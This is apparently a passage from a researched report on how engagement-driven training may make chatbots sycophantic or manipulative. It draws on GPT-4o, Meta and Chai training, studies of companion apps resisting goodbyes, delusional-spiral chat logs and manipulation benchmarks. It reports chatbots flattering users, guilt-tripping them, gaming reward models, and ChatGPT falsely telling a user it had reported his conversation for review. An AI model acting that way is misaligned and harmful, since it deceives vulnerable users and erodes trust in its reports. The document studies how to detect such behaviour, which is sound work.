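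This is strong evidence that training made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Two versions behaved noticeably differently within days of each other, and OpenAI, which has access to the training records, blamed its reward signals. That explanation also fits the mathematics of how training amplifies raters' preferences. The evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular is weaker, because the update changed several things at once and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a comparison with the same update without those ratings.

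The way OpenAI chose among candidate models may also have contributed. HH was the most popular of several candidates, and choosing the one that users preferred and returned to daily would have favoured a flattering model even if OpenAI had trained none of them on thumbs ratings.

The rollback returned ChatGPT to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had started receiving emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The thumbs signal added in April therefore can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring, and at most explains why HH was worse than GG.

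There is less evidence that the update manipulated people. OpenAI acknowledges that the model went beyond flattery, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. A chatbot that regularly encouraged impulsive decisions because people liked the encouragement would meet the working definition of manipulation, but OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of sycophancy as exploiting evaluators' quirks to look preferable without improving. That describes feedback gaming, which means getting good feedback by influencing the person who gives it instead of serving them better. HH is a plausible example, but a thumbs-up for flattery doesn't show that the flattery impaired anyone's judgement.

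The A/B test did measure one effect on people, since HH made users more likely to return, but a return visit is as ambiguous as a thumbs-up. The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but it had no comparison group, and HH was live for only about four days.

### Training on continued use

In the GPT-4o update, approval was one reward signal among several. Some companion apps have optimized directly for continued use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot in the paper was a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.

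The researchers labelled replies automatically. In their final version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. They trained a small reward model to predict this label and used it to choose among four drafts of each reply (best-of-N selection), without retraining the chatbot. Conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without a reward model.

A gain of that size doesn't require a dramatic change in any single reply. For example, if users have a 10% chance of leaving after each reply, conversations average ten turns. Cutting that chance to 6% raises the average to nearly 17. Someone reading a few transcripts might not notice what the chatbot was doing differently.

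Conversation length and return visits were also partly separate. A reward model that predicted whether the user would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Another, which predicted whether the user would accept the reply without requesting a new one, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised that share by 24.7%. A third combined both targets and raised it by 30.3%. This suggests that many people came back because the replies were better rather than because the chatbot had kept them talking.

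The continuation label rewards the wrong thing in some conversations. A reply counts as a failure if the employee with the miserable job gets a clear answer and closes the app, but as a success if it leaves them anxious and they write back. Meta's heart reactions had the opposite flaw of rewarding the chatbot for ending conversations. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine which tactics their reward model favoured. Engagement also depends on things unrelated to influence. For example, adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

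### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at Meta, which lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team went through 15 versions of the underlying model, starting from Llama 3.1. It tested the first seven mainly inside the company and deployed the other eight to the public.

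Each cycle began with conversations from the current version. Annotators chose the more engaging of two possible replies, and the team trained its main reward model on these choices. It also trained smaller models to predict, for example, whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a heart or a thumbs-up. The team trained the new chatbot first on high-scoring draft replies and then through reinforcement learning against the main reward model. It then compared the new chatbot with the existing version in a week-long A/B test and used the deployed model's conversations in the next cycle.

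The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at least once. The table gives the percentage change for each public version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
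| V9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| V11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. In their detailed results, six did. Only four of those (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both by more than chance could easily explain, but those four are still good evidence that the updates made people use the product more.

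The updates changed more than conversational style. Some of the growth came from letting characters send pictures, including ones users hadn't asked for. The team also reduced unnecessary refusals and stopped the model from answering Hindi speakers in English. All of these changes could increase use without manipulating anyone.

Other changes are harder to judge. The team tracked "preachy" replies as a fault, and the share of replies free of preachiness rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11. This may have spared users some lectures, but a useful warning, such as one about quitting a job without savings, can also sound preachy, and the published measures don't show whether such warnings disappeared too. The paper reports safety checks and many measures of style, but no measure of manipulation or users' well-being.

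The paper does discuss reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. In its main example, V12, the reward model rated the new version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, yet people used V12 slightly less. The researchers concluded that V12 had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of the reward model that didn't match real users' preferences. They then adopted a ceiling of 65% for this figure. The ceiling doesn't cleanly separate good versions from bad ones, since V14 reached 68.1% and was one of the most successful.

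The researchers also decided not to use predictions of user behaviour directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so training on this signal would reproduce the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Users also save the thumbs-up for the final answer rather than giving it to a clarifying question, so the signal favours long answers over questions. A model trained on it might advise the employee to resign before it asks whether they have savings.

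Even after this decision, the team used predictions of whether users would keep talking or give a thumbs-up to help choose the drafts the model learned from. This optimizes for user behaviour less strongly than a direct reward would, but replies that keep people talking are still more likely to become training examples.

A larger gap in this approach to reward hacking is that a developer can't use engagement to check for manipulation that works by increasing it. The team recognized V12 as a failure because its score rose while engagement fell. If a version had kept users longer by making them feel guilty about leaving, both numbers would have risen and the version would have looked like a success.

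Meta's heart experiment gives clearer evidence of cause, because only the weight on predicted hearts varied. Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be most open to emotional influence. The predicted-heart score also tended to penalize appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Giving predicted hearts more weight lowered scores on a separate helpfulness model, by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, although lower helpfulness isn't the same as manipulation.

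### What companies disclose

Companies differ in how much they have published about these signals. Meta's two papers are unusually detailed. One Meta team used predicted hearts as a direct reward, while the other decided against using such predictions that way. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two popular companion apps, as opaque. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but a test of a model's replies doesn't show which user signals went into its training.

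OpenAI has named several kinds of reward signal but has not given their weights. After the April update, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good. Longer-term measures would probably help against flattery that people soon tire of, but they could also reward slower kinds of influence, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments on selection suggest.

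OpenAI tracks return visits and calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism expects this to increase engagement, even if it also makes the model more sycophantic. That could happen, but user signals include complaints, which a developer could also use to train flattery out of a model.

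A target for daily users can affect which model the company releases, though the target isn't a reward signal. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can set how warm and enthusiastic those models are. Someone who chooses a "friendly" style has asked for warmth, so the warmth isn't unrequested influence, but flattery that distorts their decisions could be.

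### Is engagement pressure a design choice?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to increase return visits, and the chatbot learns to make users doubt their friends' advice. The company never asked for this tactic, and people disagree about whether the company designed the manipulation.

Those who call such behaviour a side effect can point to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy, the update's separate changes had looked beneficial, and the company withdrew the model within days. The newsletter Interconnects describes the model as slightly broken, a common problem in AI development that can be very hard to diagnose. Developers also can't reliably predict which tactic a reward will produce. For instance, Meta's models trained on heart reactions said goodbye early, which was hardly a scheme to keep people online.

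On the other view, the company chose the reward, the tests and the winning candidate, and could have expected trouble from a reward for pleasing people or keeping them online. Gretchen Krueger, who examined the risks of companion chatbots in 2020 while working on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Longreads (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user". A count of monthly users does not distinguish harmed users from satisfied ones, but that defect could result from carelessness as easily as from design.

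The side-effect view is more accurate about how the tactic arose, but the design view is more persuasive about responsibility. The tactic is emergent in the sense used here, even though the company deliberately created the pressure that produced it. The company is still partly responsible, just as a manager who pays staff only for sales and never checks what they tell customers is partly responsible for their lies, despite not having designed them.

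If developers discover that a tactic manipulates users and release the model because the tactic raises engagement, the manipulation is a choice and no longer an accident of training. The case is less clear for GG, a sycophantic model that OpenAI put back into service, reportedly for its technical abilities. OpenAI tolerated the flattery but did not necessarily want it.

Engagement is not a bad goal in itself. Novelists want people to keep reading, and a companion app that bores its users doesn't help them. Optimizing for engagement is more worrying when people rely on the chatbot for advice, when the company measures only whether they keep using it, and when nobody checks how the chatbot keeps them using it.

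### Records needed to trace the cause

An outside investigator would need matched versions of a model to trace a manipulative tactic to feedback training. Researchers with access to Meta's three heart models, for example, could have run manipulation tests on each. For GPT-4o, the most useful comparison would be between HH and a version trained the same way without the thumbs signal. The investigator would also need each version's system prompt and memory settings, because OpenAI's Sunday-night change altered the chatbot's behaviour before the rollback began.

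An investigator with access to the reward model could run a more direct test by writing pairs of replies that differ only in the tactic, such as a plain goodbye and one that makes the user feel guilty, and checking which scores higher. Chai Research is more open than most companies here. It released its models and the anonymized conversations and labels it used.

Training may still be the cause of a tactic that has no effect on the reward model's scores. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to their reward model, and the chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. A manipulative habit could spread the same way when one version's conversations are used to train the next, so the investigator would need those conversations too.

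To separate the effects of training from those of selection, the investigator would need the full list of candidate models, including the rejected ones, with their A/B results and the rule for choosing a winner. Results should be broken down by type of conversation, because averages can hide a tactic that works on a few users. Notes from testers and from the launch meeting would show what the company knew when it chose. OpenAI has published a summary of that decision, and the details of its tone team's objections became public because employees talked to reporters.

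## Signs of manipulation in conversations

People outside a company rarely see its training records, so they have to look for manipulation in the conversations. Seven signs can suggest manipulation, but each has innocent explanations. An investigator can often test these explanations by changing one detail of a conversation, having the chatbot reply again, and checking whether the suspicious feature changes too. A chatbot's replies vary at random, so a fair test needs many replies to each version.

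### Guilt, fear and false urgency

Suppose the employee with the miserable job mentions another offer, and the chatbot replies that only a coward would turn it down and that they must resign today. If the offer expires tonight, the urgency may be justified. An investigator can check by rerunning the conversation with the deadline moved to next month. If the chatbot still tells the employee to resign today, the deadline doesn't explain the urgency. The employee may also have asked for a pep talk, which earlier messages would show.

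*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses a real case with a great deal of false urgency. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT convinced a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws he had supposedly discovered. The transcripts run to more than a million words.

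No real emergency explains these warnings, but ChatGPT may have been mistaken about the discovery rather than steering Brooks. Brooks also repeatedly asked ChatGPT to confirm the discovery, which it did more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, writing for a psychiatry podcast. They note that he had no psychiatric history. To test for honest error, researchers could give the same model his mathematics in a new conversation and present it as a stranger's work. If the model found the flaws there, ignorance would not explain why it reassured Brooks.

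### Resistance to goodbyes

A goodbye is a useful place to look because the user has just said what they want. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to one. They held 200 conversations on each app, said goodbye after four exchanges, and checked the reply for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
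- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 59% of replies to goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, used none. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The replies are still good evidence of how often the apps use these tactics without being asked. They are weaker evidence about typical conversations, because many users never say goodbye. In three sets of conversations with human users, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell.

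Some of these replies may be innocent. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, includes remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might make out of politeness. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character described as a jealous lover will cling to anyone. To test this explanation, an investigator could give the same model a plain character description, or have the user ask in advance for a simple goodnight. If the model still clung to the user after both changes, its behavior would be hard to attribute to the role.

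De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows their average behavior after the reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
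| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Leaving will hurt the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 |

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the tactics must have caused the difference. Curiosity and anger helped explain it, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. A second experiment found that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. However, the measured effect is a short delay, and nobody tested whether repeated exposure changes how much people use an app.

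Complaints would be a poor way to detect the most effective tactic, the hint. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The hint made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it, but restraint and claims of hurt made them more likely to say both.

De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the tactics come from optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used them, although its developer had published a method for choosing replies that keep users writing. The apps differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against a training effect, but it shows that a high rate of the tactics does not reliably indicate how a company trained its model.

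### One-sided omission

A user wants to lend their savings to a brother who is starting a business. The chatbot praises the user's generosity and explains how to write a loan agreement, but never mentions that the brother might not repay the loan. It may have kept the answer short, treated the risk as obvious, or failed to identify it.

An investigator can rule out ignorance by asking the chatbot directly what could go wrong. If it immediately lists the risk of default, it had the information. To rule out brevity, the investigator can ask for a longer answer and see whether it adds the main risk or minor details. The most informative test is to vary what the user hopes for. If the chatbot warns a reluctant lender about default but not an eager one, the omission depends on what the user wants to hear.

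Omissions are hard to find in large collections of conversations because a labelling system has to identify what a reply should have contained. Most chat-log studies instead label what the chatbot said, so they could miss a chatbot that leaves out risks, as the one in Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting learned to do.

### False claims of feeling or ability

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them reached through a support group. An LLM labelled the messages using 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as implying or claiming feelings or consciousness. In one of these, the chatbot said it believed in the user "with every ounce of my soul".

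A chatbot's claim to have feelings may come from a story the user asked for, or from the human writing the model learned to imitate. The claim is more suspicious if it appears when it could influence the user. If a chatbot denies having feelings when a user asks out of curiosity, but says it is heartbroken when the same user wants to cancel a subscription, the claim is more than a figure of speech. If it claims feelings equally often in both situations, imitation is a better explanation.

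Claims a model makes about its own abilities are easier to check. When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and later that it had manually triggered a moderation flag. A few hours after that, it said the conversation was marked for human review. According to Adler, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT can't trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

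The chatbot's claims to have filed a report were false and could have stopped Brooks from contacting OpenAI himself. But language models often misdescribe their own abilities, and a user's demand for a report makes "I have reported it" a likely reply. The investigator could repeat the exchange with a user who is afraid of being reported. If the chatbot still claimed to have filed a report, it would be making the same mistake regardless of what the user wanted. If it told only the frightened user the truth, that it can't file reports, the false claim would look more like a way of pleasing people.

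Automatic labels are especially unreliable for detecting when a chatbot has misrepresented its abilities. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the labelling model of Moore and colleagues scored only 0.08 against human raters, who scored 0.45 with each other.

### Escalation over turns

Manipulation may build up slowly, with each reply going a little further than the last. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would give the user false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. This measure is broader than manipulation, since it includes users who ask Claude to write a breakup message and send it unchanged.

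About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most conversations with moderate or severe potential for this distortion escalated. Typically, a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Some users moved from a vague suspicion to an elaborate story about surveillance, with Claude confirming each step. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions were mostly stable. These patterns are approximate because they come from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

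*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 people's chat histories to try to tell whether the chatbot drives the escalation or only follows the user. Its statistical model uses earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether a later one will, and estimates how strongly each side influences the other and itself. Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence, roughly tripling the estimated odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

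A chatbot can keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its earlier replies, without adapting to the user. To test this, an investigator could replace those replies with sober ones and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the chatbot's next reply is also sober, its original replies caused the escalation.

Mehta and colleagues found that their predictions improved significantly when they included the chatbot's influence on users, but they warn that this doesn't prove causation. For example, a user may hint at a belief in a way the labels miss. If the chatbot picks up the hint and states the belief openly before the user does, the data would wrongly suggest that the belief came from the chatbot.

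### Why longer conversations prove little

Moore and colleagues also measured how long conversations continued after each kind of message. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Chatbots may be using affection to keep people talking, but these correlations don't establish that.

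The analysis can't show that romantic messages make conversations longer. It compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, such as halfway through, but a conversation with 500 messages left at its halfway point must have about 1,000 in total. The result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, which may be long for other reasons.

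People who stay longer also prompt different replies. For example, people looking for company might send 200 messages whatever the chatbot says, and often express affection, which it returns, while people looking for a recipe might send ten messages and express none. Affectionate replies would then predict long conversations without lengthening them. In the real logs, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest shortly after the user did.

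A randomized experiment like the goodbye study can show that a reply makes conversations longer, but not that the model aims to prolong them, because a reply copied from romantic fiction could have the same effect. To establish that aim, researchers would have to show that the model switches tactics when one fails to keep the user, or that rewarding longer conversations in training made the reply more common.

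### Different treatment of susceptible users

A chatbot might challenge a confident user's plan to stop taking medication but support the same plan when the user seems lonely and dependent on the chatbot. This could be innocent, because good advice depends on the person. A doctor speaks differently to a frightened patient, and the two users may have described different symptoms. To check, an investigator can keep the message identical and change only the stored notes about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with their two restaurant owners. The difference is suspicious only if the more susceptible user gets worse advice, not just gentler wording.

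*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika treated real users in about 47,000 turns of conversation. An LLM sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress or requests for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or follow-up questions. The team then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

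Chu and colleagues make clear that the reward they estimated is not the one the company used in training. Their estimates also predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts of which replies followed which messages. The method therefore describes the chatbots' habits but can't show why they have them.

When users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question than with other users. Replika was 26 points more likely to ask these high-scoring users a question when they described inner distress, and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs. None of these differences remained statistically significant after the strictest correction, and the groups may have described different problems. Asking fewer questions isn't manipulation, though it could leave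 a vulnerable person with less help thinking through a problem.

Chu and colleagues also followed 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, with memory switched on. When users described inner distress, the chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, and the chance that the chatbot would set a boundary, push back or refer them elsewhere rose by about 4. Most of that rise came from boundaries and referrals, the opposite of what one would expect from a chatbot trying to keep people talking. The study also shows that a chatbot's treatment of a user can change over several weeks without new training, so such a change alone is not a sign that the company has retrained the model.

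### Influence that follows approval

The last sign is that the chatbot influences users in whatever direction earns good feedback, even when this is bad for them. Suppose a user asks whether a former partner still loves them, and the chatbot says yes with 90% certainty. The user is delighted, but the chatbot can't know the answer. Detecting this sign requires evidence of the user's interests besides their rating, such as a checkable fact or the user's later regret.

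Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice.

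The last two results depend partly on how the researchers identified the cases. They judged that users had adopted false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to give a thumbs-up. They often judged that users had acted against their own values from expressions of regret, which go with a thumbs-down. People who come for validation may also give more thumbs-up whatever answer they receive. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

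Feedback may also stay uncorrected after a user regrets trusting the model. After Brooks reported what had happened to him, OpenAI's support team encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or otherwise problematic response. A few late thumbs-downs would not undo any approval he had given during the weeks when he believed ChatGPT.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model did not score these replies higher overall, but it did not reliably score them lower either. This is some evidence against a strong training effect in that system, but not in one that rewards thumbs-up ratings directly.

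### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector is usually wrong when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. A detector catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 others. Only

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

of its alarms would be right.

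The labels used by Moore and colleagues show the same problem in practice. Human raters checked 280 randomly chosen pairs of one message and one code. The code applied in about 9% of them. The LLM flagged 49 pairs, and the raters agreed with only 19, or 39%. If the code had applied in 1 pair in 1,000 and the LLM had made errors at the same rates, fewer than 1% of its flags would have been right. The researchers recommend using the tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

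Small classifier errors can also distort estimates of how common manipulation is. If the classifier had wrongly flagged just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, about two thirds of the cases behind the 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion potential would have been false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that figure doesn't measure how often it rated ordinary conversations as severe. They caution against treating their rates as precise.

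One solution is to look where the behaviour is common. If the detector from the first example checked replies to goodbyes on companion apps, where De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 37.4% of cases, about 91% of its alarms would be correct. A second check also helps, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models that both mistake role-play for sincerity will raise the same false alarms.

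Comparing two versions of a chatbot avoids part of the problem, since false alarms should affect both about equally. But if training doubled the rate of manipulation from 1 to 2 conversations in 1,000, the share of flagged conversations would rise only from 5.09% to 5.17%. Detecting that rise reliably would take about a million conversations from each version. Training might also make the chatbot's style warmer and so cause more false alarms, which would look like more manipulation.

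### Which signs discriminate best

A sign is more useful the more common it is in manipulative conversations than in innocent ones. In the example above, the detector's alarm is 18 times as common in manipulative conversations (90% against 5%). If a companion app's chatbot claimed to have feelings in 60% of manipulative conversations and 30% of innocent ones, the claim would only double the odds of manipulation. Emotional language, claims of feeling and escalation are weak signs because role-play, imitation and the user's own requests often produce them in innocent conversations too.

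Resisting a goodbye is stronger evidence because the user's wish is clear. An omission is also stronger evidence when the chatbot demonstrably has the missing information. The strongest evidence combines the last two signs, when a chatbot gives worse advice specifically to the people who will thank it for that advice. Ignorance, a fixed persona or a habit of brevity would affect everyone who sent the same message, so none of them explains why the advice gets worse only when the user is likely to approve. This pattern also fits the working definition most closely.

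Finding such evidence requires matched conversations, but donated chat histories often lack the details needed to recreate the original setup. Moore and colleagues could not identify which model 9 of their 19 participants had used, and Chu and colleagues could not see how users had configured their Character.AI characters.

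## Tests that do not use human participants

Researchers who write their own test conversations can make as many pairs as they need that differ in only one detail, which donated chat histories rarely contain. They can run these pairs on any version of a model, even before its release. The tests can measure how often a model manipulates and, with the right checkpoints, show whether training caused it. They can't measure efficacy, because there is no person whose beliefs or decisions could change.

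### What the prompt must leave out

A test that instructs the model to persuade an employee to resign measures obedience. Permission such as "you may use any tactic" is also a problem, because it suggests that the researcher expects tactics. Hints are harder to avoid. A sales target, a list of the user's weaknesses, or an instruction to plan a strategy before replying each suggests what kind of conversation the researcher wants.

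A test user's messages can also ask for the behavior being tested. If an employee writes "please tell me I'm right to quit," a model that agrees is partly following a request. A better test message would describe the job and the employee's savings, then ask what to do. The rest of the setup should match the real product. If a companion app's instructions tell the chatbot to keep people talking, researchers can run the same conversations with and without that instruction to see how much of the manipulation remains without it.

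Clean prompts make manipulation rarer and so harder to find. If a model manipulates in 1 reply out of 1,000, a test of 300 independent replies has a 74% chance of finding no manipulation. Even if none of the 300 replies is manipulative, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Researchers therefore have good reason to add some pressure, as long as they report it and apply it equally to every model they compare.

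### Tests that give the model a goal

The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, from the research organization FAR.AI, tells a model to persuade a user of a claim. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran it on three models from late 2025. On plainly harmful topics, such as violence and human trafficking, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade the user less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Some prompts told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time when the prompt left out both that instruction and a sentence calling the task a research study.

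This test measures compliance, which helps in judging whether extremists could use a model, but it provides little evidence about unasked manipulation. A model might refuse every such request and still flatter people into bad decisions, or comply but never push anyone without instructions. The fine-tuning experiment by Chang and colleagues came closer to testing unasked persuasion because it removed the instruction to persuade.

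*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, in 1,000 scenarios on topics such as emotional troubles, purchases and life plans. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine models.

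However, the prompt asks for much of this behaviour. It calls the model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), and lists the user's vulnerabilities. It also tells the model never to mention the target and to write down, before each reply, how it will reach the target. Two of the three most common strategies in the results, "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging", largely consist of hiding a goal behind apparent agreement or neutrality. A model that simply obeys the instruction to keep its target secret is therefore likely to be counted as using both.

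Yue and colleagues also changed the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. When they gave it extra goals, such as prolonging the conversation, these scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted about equally well under both sets of instructions. Some of DeepSeek's other tactics were most common under the original instructions, which the researchers see as a sign of spontaneous manipulation. But the original instructions also contained a hidden target, so the benchmark can measure only how much models manipulate when they have one.

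### Tests that vary or omit the goal

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, varied the instructions systematically. They ran 13,590 scenarios from six settings with six models, which they label Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The technical identifiers they list for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so it is unclear which versions they tested.

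| Setting | The model's task | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | State how much it values a shared resource | Overstating the value by more than 10% |
| Village commons | Contribute tokens to a common pool | Tokens held back |
| Debate | Argue for the false side of a factual question | Shifts in the beliefs of LLM jurors |
| Sales | Answer a buyer's five questions about a product | Misleading or false answers |
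| Committee | Rate candidates, one of whom it is tied to | Inflated ratings for that candidate |
| Inbox triage | Sort 20 emails for a manager | Burying messages on a sensitive topic |

The researchers varied the instructions in each setting, which either forbade manipulation, encouraged cooperation, did not mention the subject, encouraged self-interest or permitted manipulation. They also varied the incentive, from none to a strong one, and how much the model stood to gain from manipulating. The conditions with no added instruction and no incentive come closest to testing for manipulation that nobody asked for. Even there, the debater has to argue for something false and the committee member knows about its tie to a candidate.

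Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of the first five settings. The average rank correlation between settings was only 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting is a poor predictor of its rank in another. The rankings for debate and sales were partly reversed relative to each other (−0.54).

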